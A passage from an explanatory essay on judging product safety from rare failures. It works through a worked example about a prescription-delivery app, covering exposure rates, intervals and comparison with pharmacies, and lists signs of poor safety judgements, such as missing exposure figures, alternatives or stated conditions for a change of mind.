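Rosa then checks whether some patients face a higher risk than average. Both patients took heart pills, which made up 400,000 of the 10 million prescriptions. The rate for heart pills is therefore five admissions per million prescriptions, against two per million at high-street pharmacies. With only two cases, the interval runs from 0.6 to 18 per million, so the app may be no worse than the pharmacies. Rosa also noticed this group only after seeing the cases, and any two patients have something in common. Still, somebody who takes heart pills could reasonably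 collect them from a pharmacy until the company replaces the printer.

Finally, she writes down what would change her mind. Eight more admissions among the same 10 million prescriptions would raise her estimate to the pharmacies' rate, so she would reconsider if she learned that the company had reported fewer than one in five admissions.

With 10,000 prescriptions, Rosa would leave the app at once. If the app were as safe as a pharmacy, the chance of two or more admissions would be about 1 in 20,000, and a regulator would have good reason to pause the service. Rosa would go back after an independent engineer confirmed the repair, or after about two million more prescriptions without an admission.

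### Signs of a badly made judgement

You can often spot a poor judgement without redoing the calculation, because it lacks an exposure figure. Without that figure, you can't tell whether the failures are alarming. Two admissions led Rosa to stay in one case and leave in the other, so neither "only two incidents" nor "yet another incident" is informative on its own.

A judgement that a product is "too dangerous" or "perfectly safe" is also incomplete if it doesn't name an alternative. For example, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was a good choice for people who could get no other vaccine, but a worse choice for people who had alternatives.

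It's also a bad sign if someone can't say what would change their verdict. An opponent of robotaxis who objects to their crash record should be able to name an acceptable crash rate, and a supporter should be able to name one that would justify taking the cars off the road. It is best to ask both before the next accident, because afterwards they can pick a number that suits the answer they already have.
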